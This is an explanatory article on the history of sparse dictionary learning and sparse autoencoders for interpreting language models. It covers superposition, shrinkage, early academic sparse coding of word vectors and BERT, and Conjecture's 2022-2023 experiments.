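# Sparse dictionary learning on language models before Anthropic scaled it: the work of 2022 and 2023, its influence and its credit

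## Superposition and how a sparse autoencoder undoes it

Sparse dictionary learning takes many data points and tries to find a large collection of building blocks, the dictionary, such that each point is a sum of only a few of them. Since 2022 researchers have used it to break down the internal activity of language models, mostly with a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder. Academics had already spent years applying sparse coding, the same idea under an older name, to representations of text. Staff of the start-up Conjecture published an interim report on the method in December 2022, and researchers outside the large laboratories followed with replications and a paper by September 2023. The AI company Anthropic made the method famous in October 2023 and applied it to a production model in May 2024. It is hard to judge how much the earlier work mattered to the later without knowing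 what problem these researchers were trying to solve.

A language model reads text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. It is a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Most of the work below treats an activation as a vector, so a list of 512 numbers is an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. Two kinds of activation matter here in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. One is the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The other comes from the MLP layer, which passes each token's vector through a set of neurons that each output one number.

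Many neurons respond to more than one kind of input, which makes them less useful to study individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in one image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and can infer little about the input from knowing that one is active.

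The alternative is to look for meaning in directions. A direction in activation space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a single neuron is the simplest case. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language systems assigned to words, gave an early hint. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". In this literature, a feature is a direction meant to stand for one property of the input. In this view, the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property. Researchers dispute whether such units exist in the model, and the definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper that prompted much of the later work, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature, worked with one and said they were not very attached to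 it.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use this extra room to store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it looks slightly active too. Interference is low if most features are absent most of the time. The hypothesis would also explain polysemantic neurons, because with more features than neurons each neuron has to take part in several.

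### The toy models of September 2022

The idea was older than the 2022 paper. What Elhage and colleagues added was a network small enough to check. They made up data in which each item is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, with m numbers, and the same matrix transposed has to restore it:

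x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the researchers chose.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on how sparse they are. When the features are always present, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions.

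An example with two features in one dimension shows why. Suppose the first feature points to +1 and the second to −1. If only the first is active, h is 1, and the network computes +1 for the first feature and −1 for the second. The ReLU then changes the −1 to the correct value, zero. The network loses the features only when both are active, because they cancel. If each is active a tenth of the time, independently, this happens in one item out of a hundred, so sharing a dimension works well when features are rare.

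Elhage and colleagues also varied the sparsity and relative importance of the two features. The second feature was either ignored, stored in superposition or given the dimension to itself, and they called the sharp boundaries between these outcomes a phase change. In another experiment, they trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the inputs were sparse enough, the networks handled more features than they had neurons, which shows that networks can do some computation in superposition as well as store features in it. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced parts of the paper before it came out.

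None of this establishes that large language models work the same way. The researchers expected superposition itself to carry over but were much less sure of the geometry. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they look, since they can also arise when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

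### Three ways out

If superposition hides the features, there are three broad remedies, and Elhage and colleagues set out the costs of each.

One approach is to build models without superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on the size of the hidden activations is enough to remove it, though the error rises. In a real model, the loss in performance could be severe. Language models store information about people of very modest fame, whose names appear less than once in a million tokens, and superposition is a compact way to store it. The paper suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which switch on only a fraction of their neurons at a time, might keep the loss tolerable.

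Another approach is to leave the model alone and find the overlapping directions afterwards, by dictionary learning. This doesn't harm the model's performance, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. It is also hard to scale. For a large model, the data would be a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need a thousand times as many entries as there are neurons, or more.

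The hybrid remedy is to train a model with somewhat less superposition and then decode what remains. If training has settled on the amount of superposition that gives the lowest error, reducing it slightly should barely raise the error.

The first of these proposals met an objection that is not in the 2022 paper. Bricken and colleagues report training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and finding the neurons polysemantic anyway. They explain why with an example in which four equally common situations, A to D, are each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens,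 but the loss is lower, at ln 2 or about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. This is a strong argument against relying on sparse activations alone, though other ways of building more readable models remain under study. Anthropic ended up using dictionary learning, as Conjecture had before it.

### The dictionary learning problem

Write x for one activation and d₁, d₂, … for the unknown feature directions. The assumption is that

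x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

where k is larger than the number of dimensions (the dictionary is overcomplete) and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any given x. The list of strengths is the code for x. Neither the directions nor the codes are known. All that researchers have is a great many activations.

Even when the directions are known, a data point alone doesn't determine its code, because there are more unknowns than equations. For example, suppose the directions are three unit vectors d₁, d₂ and d₃ in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another. This is also the best arrangement in the toy model for three equally important, equally rare features in two dimensions. If the first two features are active with strength 1, then x = d₁ + d₂, and the code (1, 1, 0) gives x. But the three vectors add up to zero, so adding the same amount t of each changes nothing, and (1+t, 1+t, t) also gives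 x for every t.

Sparsity can be used to choose among the possible codes. The usual measure of sparsity is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in the code. If strengths cannot be negative, t must be at least zero, so the L1 norm is 2 + 3t. This is smallest at t = 0, which gives the true code, (1, 1, 0).

Without the ban on negative strengths, the method would get this example wrong. Setting t = −1 gives (0, 0, −1), which has an L1 norm of 1, while the true strengths have an L1 norm of 2. The wrong solution also has fewer active features, so minimizing that number instead would give the same result. The method would return a single feature with negative strength, though that feature is absent from the input. The drawback of the ban is that a property with two opposite forms may need two dictionary entries where one signed entry would do. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)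 examines whether opposite signs need separate features.

### The autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. The sparse autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues has one hidden layer, wider than the input, with one hidden unit per dictionary feature. Its two steps are

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The encoder E is a matrix with one row per feature, which detects how strongly that feature is present. The ReLU makes the strengths non-negative and, with a negative offset in c, sets weak ones to zero. The decoder D is the dictionary itself: its columns are the directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and multiplying by f adds them up in the right proportions. The offset b lets the activations centre on a point other than zero. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over the data,

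‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty than L1, but the count does not change when a strength moves slightly, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The columns of D need a fixed length of 1 because otherwise halving every strength and doubling every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or increasing sparsity. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) had already described this loophole and the same fix in work on images. Sparse autoencoders are older than that, but *Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, noted that few papers on them used the L1 penalty, although it seemed a natural choice. Several instead pushed each unit's average activity towards a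 small target such as 0.05.

Classical dictionary learning has no encoder. For each data point, it runs a new optimisation or step-by-step search to find the best code given the current dictionary, and repeats this whenever the dictionary changes. Barez and colleagues judge that this does not scale to modern language models. A sparse autoencoder amortises the work by training an encoder once, which then produces the code for any data point in a single step.

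The encoder's single step limits what it can recover, as the three vectors in the plane show. If the rows of E are the directions themselves and there are no offsets, the encoder returns (1, 0, 0) when only the first feature is active, which is exact. When the first two are active, it returns (½, ½, 0), the right features at half strength. Doubling E corrects the pair but doubles the output for the single feature. No other choice of E and offsets works. For the first unit to output 1 whether its feature is alone, with the second or with the third, its row must be at right angles to both d₂ and d₃. In a plane, only the zero vector meets that condition, and a unit with a zero row gives the same output for every input. A classical solver could get all these cases right, or as nearly right as its penalty allows. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this shortfall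 the amortisation gap, and it vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough and well enough trained.

Bricken and colleagues saw some merit in the encoder's weakness. They worried that a powerful solver might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas their encoder resembles one of the model's own layers. The argument is reasonable but inconclusive for deep models, because their many later layers might extract more than a one-step encoder can.

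Another problem would remain even with a better encoder. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) assume that activations are sparse, non-negative sums of fixed directions, and find that even then a dictionary with spare entries can reach zero reconstruction error without containing any of the true directions. Their result leaves out the L1 penalty, so it does not show that the full method fails this way, but it does make low reconstruction error alone poor evidence that a dictionary has found the true directions.

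### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also distorts the strengths of the features it keeps. Suppose one feature is active with a true strength of 2, the dictionary has its direction exactly right, and λ is 1. The autoencoder's best output x minimises

(2 − x)² + x

The slope is zero at x = 1.5, where the total is 1.75. The true answer, x = 2, has no reconstruction error, but its total is higher, at 2, so the autoencoder gives 1.5.

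If a feature's true strength is g and the penalty is λ, the best output is g − λ/2, or zero if g is below λ/2. Every feature above that threshold shrinks by the same amount, so weaker features lose a larger share of their strength. Wright and Sharkey derived this in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024). In their version the shrinkage also grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, which follows if the squared error is averaged over dimensions while the penalty is summed. Statisticians had known the effect for decades. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces it to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties in regression.

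*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured the size of the effect by repeating a test that Gao and colleagues devised. The test keeps the features that a trained autoencoder selects for each input and refits only their strengths to minimise reconstruction error. With an L1 autoencoder, the strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. With a top-k autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest strengths and has no L1 penalty, the average did not change. This is good evidence that the L1 penalty causes the effect.

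Top-k is one remedy. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They split the encoder into one part that decides which features are active and another, free of the penalty, that estimates how strongly each is active. Both remedies reached language-model work in 2024, so the autoencoders of 2022 and 2023 used the plain L1 penalty and tended to understate the strength of the features they found.

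## Academic sparse coding of text representations up to 2023

Sparse coding comes from the study of vision. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary of basic patterns from small patches of natural photographs, adjusting the codes and the dictionary in turn. Most of the patterns were short edges, each with its own position, angle and scale, and they resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. In 1997 Olshausen and Field extended the method to overcomplete dictionaries and suggested that the visual cortex might use one too.

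Language researchers took up the idea in the 2010s. Olshausen himself is a co-author of three of the later papers described below.

### Word vectors

Word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, were standard inputs to language software by 2015, but a single number in such a vector meant little to a reader. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) replaced these vectors with longer ones, called codes, made mostly of zeros. They minimised the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the codes and a small penalty on the size of the dictionary entries. Vectors of 300 numbers became codes of 3,000 numbers, more than 90% of which were zero. The average score across seven language tasks and four kinds of input vector rose from 71.0 to 75.2.

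The researchers used a word intrusion test to check whether people could interpret the new sparse dimensions. A judge sees five words, four that score highest on one dimension and one that scores low on it, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three judges averaged 57% on the original dimensions and 71% on the sparse ones. The researchers had picked the dimensions that varied most across the vocabulary, so these figures may not hold for a typical dimension.

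Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the vector of a word with several meanings is close to a weighted sum of the vectors those meanings would have had as separate words. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ones, retrained the vectors and found that each new vector was close to a weighted sum of the two old ones. They then used sparse coding to separate the meanings of real words, with about 2,000 dictionary entries and at most five per word. "Tie", for example, splits into clothing, drawn matches and other senses. They described the senses as lying in "linear superposition", six years before the Anthropic paper on toy models.

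*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) brought the sparse autoencoder to word vectors. Its network reconstructed 300-dimensional word vectors from a hidden layer of 1,000 units, whose activations served as the new word vectors. Interpretability researchers later trained autoencoders with the same basic design on language models, but with a different sparsity penalty. In *SPINE*, a cap kept all activations between 0 and 1. One term in the loss penalised any unit whose average activation over the vocabulary rose above 0.15. Another pushed each activation z towards 0 or 1 by adding z(1 − z) to the loss, which is largest when z is one half.

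Subramanian and colleagues also tried the plain L1 penalty but rejected it, because getting equally coherent dimensions required a penalty so high that reconstruction suffered. They explained why with an example of two hidden units in which each word activates exactly one unit at strength 1. The total L1 penalty is the same whether each unit fires for half the words or one unit fires for all of them and the other never fires, so the penalty does not encourage the use of every unit. They reported similar trends in their experiments. Units that never fire, later called dead features, also appeared in Anthropic's autoencoders in 2023, and its researchers reset them during training.

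SPINE's human evaluation was stricter than the one from 2015. The researchers sampled 300 of the 1,000 dimensions at random and put an intrusion question about each to three crowdworkers:

| Input vectors | Original dimensions | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The original dimensions of GloVe and word2vec, the two most widely used sets of word vectors, score barely above chance. The 2015 method scores much lower here than in its own paper, though the two results are only loosely comparable because the judges were different and the dictionary was a third of the size. Random sampling probably explains part of the drop, since scores for the original dimensions also fell sharply.

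Zhang, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, factorised word vectors with non-negative sparse coding in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019). They reported factors with clear meanings across several kinds of embedding, and used them to improve performance on word analogies. One decomposition from this line of work expresses "apple" as 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile&IT", 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism" and 0.42 of everything else.

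All of these studies used small datasets by later standards. SPINE trained on 15,000 word vectors, one per word. A language model produces a new vector for every token in every context, so the supply of vectors is practically unlimited, and what a vector represents depends on the rest of the text.

### One dictionary for a whole transformer

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun, who was then at Facebook, extended sparse coding to a transformer. They factorised the 768-dimensional residual stream of BERT, a 12-layer Google model that fills in missing words. They were dissatisfied with probing, which trains a small classifier to detect a chosen property in a model's activations, because it can only find properties that somebody has thought to look for.

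Yun et al. (2021) learned a single dictionary for all layers. Each layer adds its output to the running vector, so they expected a direction written early to persist and keep its meaning in later layers. In BERT this is only approximately true, since the model rescales the vector after each addition. They called the dictionary's directions transformer factors.

Training repeated two steps on batches of 200 word vectors:

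1. With the dictionary Φ fixed, find non-negative codes α that minimise ½‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ for each vector x. They did this with FISTA, an iterative solver, running 1,000 iterations although 300 were usually enough.
2. With the codes fixed, move Φ one step in the direction that lowers the reconstruction error, keeping every column's length at 1 or less.

In the second step they weighted words in inverse proportion to their frequency, so that every word had the same total influence and common words like "the" could not dominate the dictionary. They tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 and settled on 0.27. The run took 200,000 steps, or about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card.

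It isn't clear how large the dictionary was. Bricken and colleagues describe it as undercomplete, meaning that it had fewer directions than the activations have dimensions. Yun and colleagues write that the number of factors is typically larger than the dimension, which would make the dictionary overcomplete, but they don't give the number they used in either their method section or their appendix on the optimisation. The highest-numbered factor they print is 386, which is consistent with both descriptions. Even a dictionary somewhat larger than the activation dimension of 768 would have had to cover several layers, while the later autoencoders mostly covered one layer each.

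They averaged each factor's 1,000 strongest activations at each layer and plotted the result as a curve to see where in the model the factor was most active. Factors that peaked early usually stood for one sense of a word. Factor 30, for instance, stands for "left" as a verb. At the input, its strongest examples mix "left his family" with "left hand" and "left wing". By layer 2 most of them use the verb, and by layer 4 all of them do.

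They checked this factor against the Brown corpus, in which people have marked every word's part of speech. A classifier given only factor 30's strength at layer 4 could distinguish the verb from other uses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5. A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagger scored 94.1. The tiny lead over BERT means little, because the test covers one word and a factor chosen because it fitted. It is still striking that a single number does so well, since the dictionary was learned without labels. Other factors were less specific. The one for "light" in the sense of illumination also responds to "light-brown", an exception acknowledged in the published version.

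Factors that peaked after layer 6 mostly represented patterns across a phrase or sentence. For ten of them, the researchers counted how many of the 200 strongest activations at each of four layers fitted the factor's label. For a factor labelled as unit conversions, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", none fitted at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. For a factor labelled as misfortunes, 94% already fitted by layer 4. The factor with the weakest match, for institutions followed by their abbreviations, reached 63%.

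Yun and colleagues also wrote test sentences for a factor they had labelled "consecutive adjectives". The factor's activation was 9.5 on the original text, from a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". It was 9.2 with other enthusiastic adjectives, 8.2 with negative ones, 6.2 with neutral ones such as "smooth" and "electronic", and zero on an unrelated sentence. They took these results as confirming the label. But the neutral version has just as many adjectives in a row, so a purely grammatical detector should have responded to it about as strongly. The factor seems to respond partly to the language of reviews. These tests were the most informative in the paper because they could show that a label was wrong.

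The last group of factors responded to patterns in longer stretches of text. One factor responded to passages that repeat themselves, whatever the repeated words were, and another to the opening of a biography. To find out which words mattered, the researchers masked random words in a passage, recorded how the factor's activation changed and fitted a linear model to the results. They had to separate these factors from the phrase-level ones by hand because both kinds peak in later layers.

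All these checks concern what makes a factor active. Yun and colleagues never changed a factor inside BERT to see whether the model's output changed, so their results cannot show that BERT uses the factors. They also did not score a random sample of factors, but they acknowledged the danger of cherry-picking and put up a website where readers could browse the factors.

### Academic work in 2022 and 2023

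Academics published several studies of sparse structure in activations after the toy-models paper appeared in September 2022. The best known, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (May 2023), by Wes Gurnee of MIT and colleagues, used classifiers rather than dictionary learning. They trained each classifier to detect a chosen property from only k of a model's neurons, and varied k to see whether the property had its own neuron or was spread across several. They tested over 100 properties in seven models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers they found individual neurons that responded to many unrelated phrases, while small combinations of neurons picked out a single compound such as "social security". Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one kind of context.

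Gurnee's sparse probing results were some of the best evidence then available that real language models use superposition. Bricken and colleagues called the examples compelling but wrote only that the features "may be" in superposition. They later found features resembling two of Gurnee's, for French text and for prime factors. But sparse probing needs labelled examples of each property, a limitation Yun and colleagues had complained of, so it can only test for features that researchers have already guessed.

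Another 2023 paper, *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, was by Trenton Bricken, Rylan Schaeffer, Olshausen and Gabriel Kreiman. They trained networks to reconstruct images from noisy copies and found that the noise made the neurons fire sparsely without any sparsity penalty. The neurons also learned to detect edges, much like the patterns of 1996. SPINE had used noise in a similar way and reported 6% more sparsity at about the same reconstruction error. The experiment dealt with images and the networks' own training, so it offered no way to take apart a language model that was already trained. Bricken was also the first author of Anthropic's dictionary-learning paper that October, which shows how close the academic and industrial work had become.

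*Codebook Features*, by Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman, followed later in October 2023. They fine-tuned language models of up to 410 million parameters so that the hidden state at each layer had to be a sum of a few vectors chosen from a fixed list. The models lost only a little performance. Switching on a vector associated with a topic steered the text towards that topic, a causal test that Yun and colleagues had not attempted. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the findings may not carry over to the original. The paper also came too late to guide the first sparse autoencoders on language models. Tamkin, too, co-wrote Anthropic's paper.

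### Did academics already have the method?

Academic researchers had already developed the mathematics. They had learned overcomplete dictionaries of text vectors with an L1 penalty by 2015, used an autoencoder by 2017, and extracted readable factors from a transformer's residual stream by 2021. None of these papers combined the autoencoder with the transformer, and the combination mattered for scale. Yun's 2021 run processed at most 40 million vectors, 200 at a time, while Anthropic used 8 billion in 2023. Processing that many at Yun's pace would take about 400 days on the same graphics card. A large laboratory could have spread the work over many better cards, so Yun's solver made the research slower and more expensive, but not impossible. It was an obstacle for someone working alone. The blogger credwood, in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, adapted Yun's code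 to GPT-style models but lacked the computing power to train a dictionary for one.

Academic researchers had worked out more of the superposition argument than the later literature sometimes suggests, but not all of it. Arora and colleagues explained why one vector would hold several word senses. Elhage and colleagues made the general argument, for features of every kind, and connected it to polysemantic neurons. This gave dictionary learning a different purpose. Yun and colleagues had offered it as a visualisation tool to complement probing, but if superposition is right, it is a way to recover the variables the model itself uses, and a dictionary that is too small will miss some of them.

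That purpose calls for a recovery test, in which researchers build data from known directions and check whether the method finds them. None of the text papers tested its dictionary this way. Signal-processing researchers had run such tests years before, notably in the 2006 paper that introduced K-SVD, the dictionary-learning algorithm that Arora and colleagues used, but researchers had not yet carried the test over to the study of neural networks.

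It is less clear whether automated scoring was new in 2023. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE with an automatic measure of how well a dimension's top words belong together, which earlier work had shown to track human judgement. That measure works on lists of single words. Scoring a feature that responds to repetition, or to the opening of a biography, requires reading passages, and language models good enough to do that became available only around 2023.

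Academic interest continued, but it was scattered. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) applied SPINE to medical text, still using word vectors. Subramanian and colleagues had announced in 2017 that they were studying sparsity in the hidden layers of larger networks, which might have led them to language models five years early. Yun's paper appeared at a workshop, with public code and a method that ran on one gaming graphics card. Credwood called it the most promising work in the area, when Anthropic had published only toy-model results. The necessary methods were therefore public well before December 2022, but the field lacked a group with a reason to combine them and continue the work.

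## Conjecture's tests of December 2022 to April 2023

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, three researchers at Conjecture, a London start-up founded to work on AI alignment, wanted a way to undo superposition in language models. In December 2022, three months after Anthropic's paper on toy models, they published an interim report, *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. It began with the recovery test that the earlier papers on text had skipped.

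### Known features in synthetic data

The researchers drew 512 random directions, which served as the features, in a space of 256 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of about five features on average, with positive strengths. The researchers made some features more common than others, and some pairs more likely to appear together. By comparison, toy experiments in this field typically have fewer than ten features, which often switch on independently of one another, according to *SynthSAEBench* (2026).

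Conjecture's autoencoder had the same two steps and the same kind of L1 penalty as the one Anthropic later used, but it had no shared offset to centre the activations. Its loss did not measure whether it found the true directions, which the researchers set aside for scoring.

A small case shows why the data might reveal those directions. If three features lie at right angles in three-dimensional space and every data point mixes two of them with positive strengths, the points fill three flat quarter-planes, like the floor and two walls in the corner of a room. The true features are the edges where two of these surfaces meet, so anyone with enough points can find them. With 512 features in 256 dimensions, nobody can see the edges, but sparsity gives the data the same kind of structure.

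It was less obvious that a one-step encoder would be good enough, since it fails even for three directions in a plane. The task is easier in high dimensions because random directions are usually close to perpendicular. In 256 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions (the cosine of the angle between them) is typically within about 0.06 of zero. Suppose five features are active with strength 1 and the rows of the encoder matrix are the true directions. The unit for an active feature then has a value of 1, give or take about 0.13, while the unit for an inactive one has a value of zero, give or take about 0.14. An offset of −0.5 silences nearly all the inactive units, and doubling what remains brings the active ones back to about 1. Correlated features and unequal strengths make the real task harder, but the interference is small enough for a simple encoder to work.

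### Scoring the match

Comparing the learned dictionary with the true one column by column would not work, because the autoencoder can learn the features in any order. The researchers used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For true features t₁ to tₙ and learned features d₁, d₂ and so on,

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(tᵢ, dⱼ)

For each true feature, the formula takes the similarity of the learned feature closest to it in direction, and then averages these similarities. A perfect dictionary scores 1. If a dictionary contains two of three true features exactly, and its best match for the third has a similarity of 0.4, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3, or 0.8.

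A useless dictionary still scores above zero, because the formula always uses the best match available. With 512 random entries in 256 dimensions, the score would be about 0.2. A wrong dictionary can also score fairly high. The average direction of two true features at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so a dictionary made entirely of such averages would score at least 0.71 without containing a single true feature.

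The measure also does not penalize surplus entries, so a dictionary with all 512 true features and thousands of meaningless ones still scores 1. It does not depend on the strengths either, so it does not reflect the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes.

### What the autoencoder recovered

The simple autoencoder recovered the true features well for penalties from about 0.03 to about 0.3, so researchers would not have to find an exact value. The dictionary had to be at least as large as the number of true features, but it could be up to about eight times as large with little harm.

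This tolerance matters because nobody knows how many features a real model has, so a method that failed when the dictionary was slightly too big would be close to unusable on language models. The test also showed directly that the autoencoder had found the right directions, which a low reconstruction error could not have shown.

How well the result carries over to real activations depends on how closely they resemble the synthetic ones. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* later tested the method on small trained networks with two hidden dimensions, in which certain features tended not to occur together and each was present about half the time. The autoencoders learned combinations of features instead of the true ones, whatever the learning rate or penalty. This largely persisted even when 75% of the data contained only one true feature at a time. Features present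 half the time are far from sparse, so the test violates the method's assumption of sparsity and doesn't contradict Conjecture's result. It does show that recovering the true features depends on the statistics of the data, which are unknown in a language model.

### Choosing the settings without the answers

The researchers did not know a language model's true features, so they could not compute MMCS against them. They proposed three substitutes and tested them on the synthetic data, where the true features were known.

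One way to estimate the number of features was to look for dead features, the dictionary entries that never activate. A dictionary smaller than the number of true features uses every entry, but in a larger one some entries are surplus, and the sparsity penalty can push them to zero permanently. One can therefore enlarge the dictionary until dead features appear and take its size at that point as the estimate.

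Another way to find the right dictionary size was to look for flat regions in the loss, which the researchers called loss stickiness. If the dictionary is too small, the loss changes steadily as the penalty increases. If it is large enough, a range of penalties leads to much the same solution, and the loss barely changes across that range. They conceded that the right size was harder to identify from this pattern.

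The last check compared dictionaries with one another. A dictionary can be wrong in many ways, but there is only one set of true features, so two dictionaries that have both found it should agree. The researchers trained dictionaries of many sizes and computed the MMCS between each one and those larger than it, treating the smaller dictionary as the true features. They expected that a dictionary that was too small would learn blends of features that often occur together, and that these blends would match nothing in a larger dictionary, so agreement should peak at the right size.

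They reported that this worked, but one reader of the report drew a different conclusion from its chart. Agreement was very high over a broad range of settings and appeared to peak at half the true number of features, with a penalty of 0.18. He suggested that a small dictionary learns the most common features correctly and leaves out the rest, without blending any. Everything in it would then reappear in a larger dictionary, so the two would agree almost perfectly. If he is right, agreement is poor evidence that the smaller dictionary is complete. It is still useful as decent evidence that the features in that dictionary are real, though that wasn't the purpose of the check.

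### The first attempt on a language model

The researchers then trained autoencoders on about 15 million activations from the second layer of their own language model, which had six layers, a width of 256 and 31 million parameters. If the synthetic data were a good stand-in for these activations, the three checks should have produced similar charts for both.

The three checks did not agree. The dead-feature check pointed to over 100,000 features. The loss fell sharply at a dictionary size of about 1,000 and was flat around 32,000, but this was not enough for a confident estimate. The comparison between dictionaries did not identify a size either. Sharkey and his colleagues later described the differences between the two sets of charts as substantial.

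An estimate of 100,000 features would mean nearly 400 for every dimension, compared with two in the synthetic data. The estimate was tentative, and the other two checks failed to support it, so there was little reason to trust it. It was also alarming, because it suggested that the method would be very expensive. An autoencoder with 100,000 features on activations of width 256 has about 51 million weights in its encoder and decoder, which is more than the entire language model, and it covers only one layer. Six layers would take about 300 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the model has. If the ratio stayed the same for larger models, the method would be too expensive for anyone without a large laboratory's budget, and perhaps for the large laboratories too.

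Extracting only part of the dictionary could reduce the problem. If an autoencoder learns the most common features first, a smaller one might still explain much of what a model does. But common features aren't necessarily the important ones, because the loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation and doesn't measure how much each feature affects the model's predictions.

There were several possible reasons for the mismatch. Language models might not store features as fixed, sparse directions, in which case no setting would have worked. The dictionaries might have been too small, or the synthetic data might have lacked some property of real activations, such as noise. Or the autoencoders might not have been trained for long enough, which rough arithmetic makes plausible. If the model did have 100,000 features, with five active at a time, each would appear in only 750 of the 15 million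 activations on average, and the rarer ones in far fewer. Anthropic's autoencoders of October 2023 trained on over 500 times as much data.

### A much smaller model

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge returned to the problem in January and February 2023 and published the results that April as a set of slides, *Minor sparse coding update*. They changed both the language model and the synthetic data they compared it with. They shrank the model's residual stream from 256 dimensions to 16, kept its six layers, and trained autoencoders on the 64 neurons of the third MLP layer. They also made the synthetic data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions instead of twice as many. Feature frequencies now followed a power law, in which rare features are less rare than under the exponential decay used before.

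| | December 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| True features in the synthetic data | 512 | 512 |
| Features per dimension in the synthetic data | 2 | 8 |
| Width of the language model | 256 | 16 |
| Estimated features in the layer studied | over 100,000 | 512 to 1,024 |

This time the charts for synthetic and real data looked much more alike. The researchers dropped the loss check, mainly because they had merged the two parts of the loss into one number in a clumsy way. The other two checks suggested that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron.

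They suspected that the earlier mismatch had come from severely undertrained autoencoders. This is likely, but the new experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The model, the ratio of features to dimensions and the frequencies had all changed, and any of these might have brought the charts closer. Training the autoencoders for longer on the original model would have tested this more directly. Dictionaries also agree more by chance in the smaller space. Two random dictionaries of about 1,000 entries would have an MMCS of about 0.4 in 64 dimensions, twice the chance level in the first synthetic test.

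The slides also gave the first descriptions of what the features responded to. The researchers labelled features by reading the passages that activated them most strongly. Feature 591 responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", feature 324 to commas after numbers, and feature 570 to the first 9 in years such as 1945. Others responded to Greek letters, to units of time or distance, or to patients in a medical context. Most of the labels concern single tokens or punctuation, about what one would expect from a model this small.

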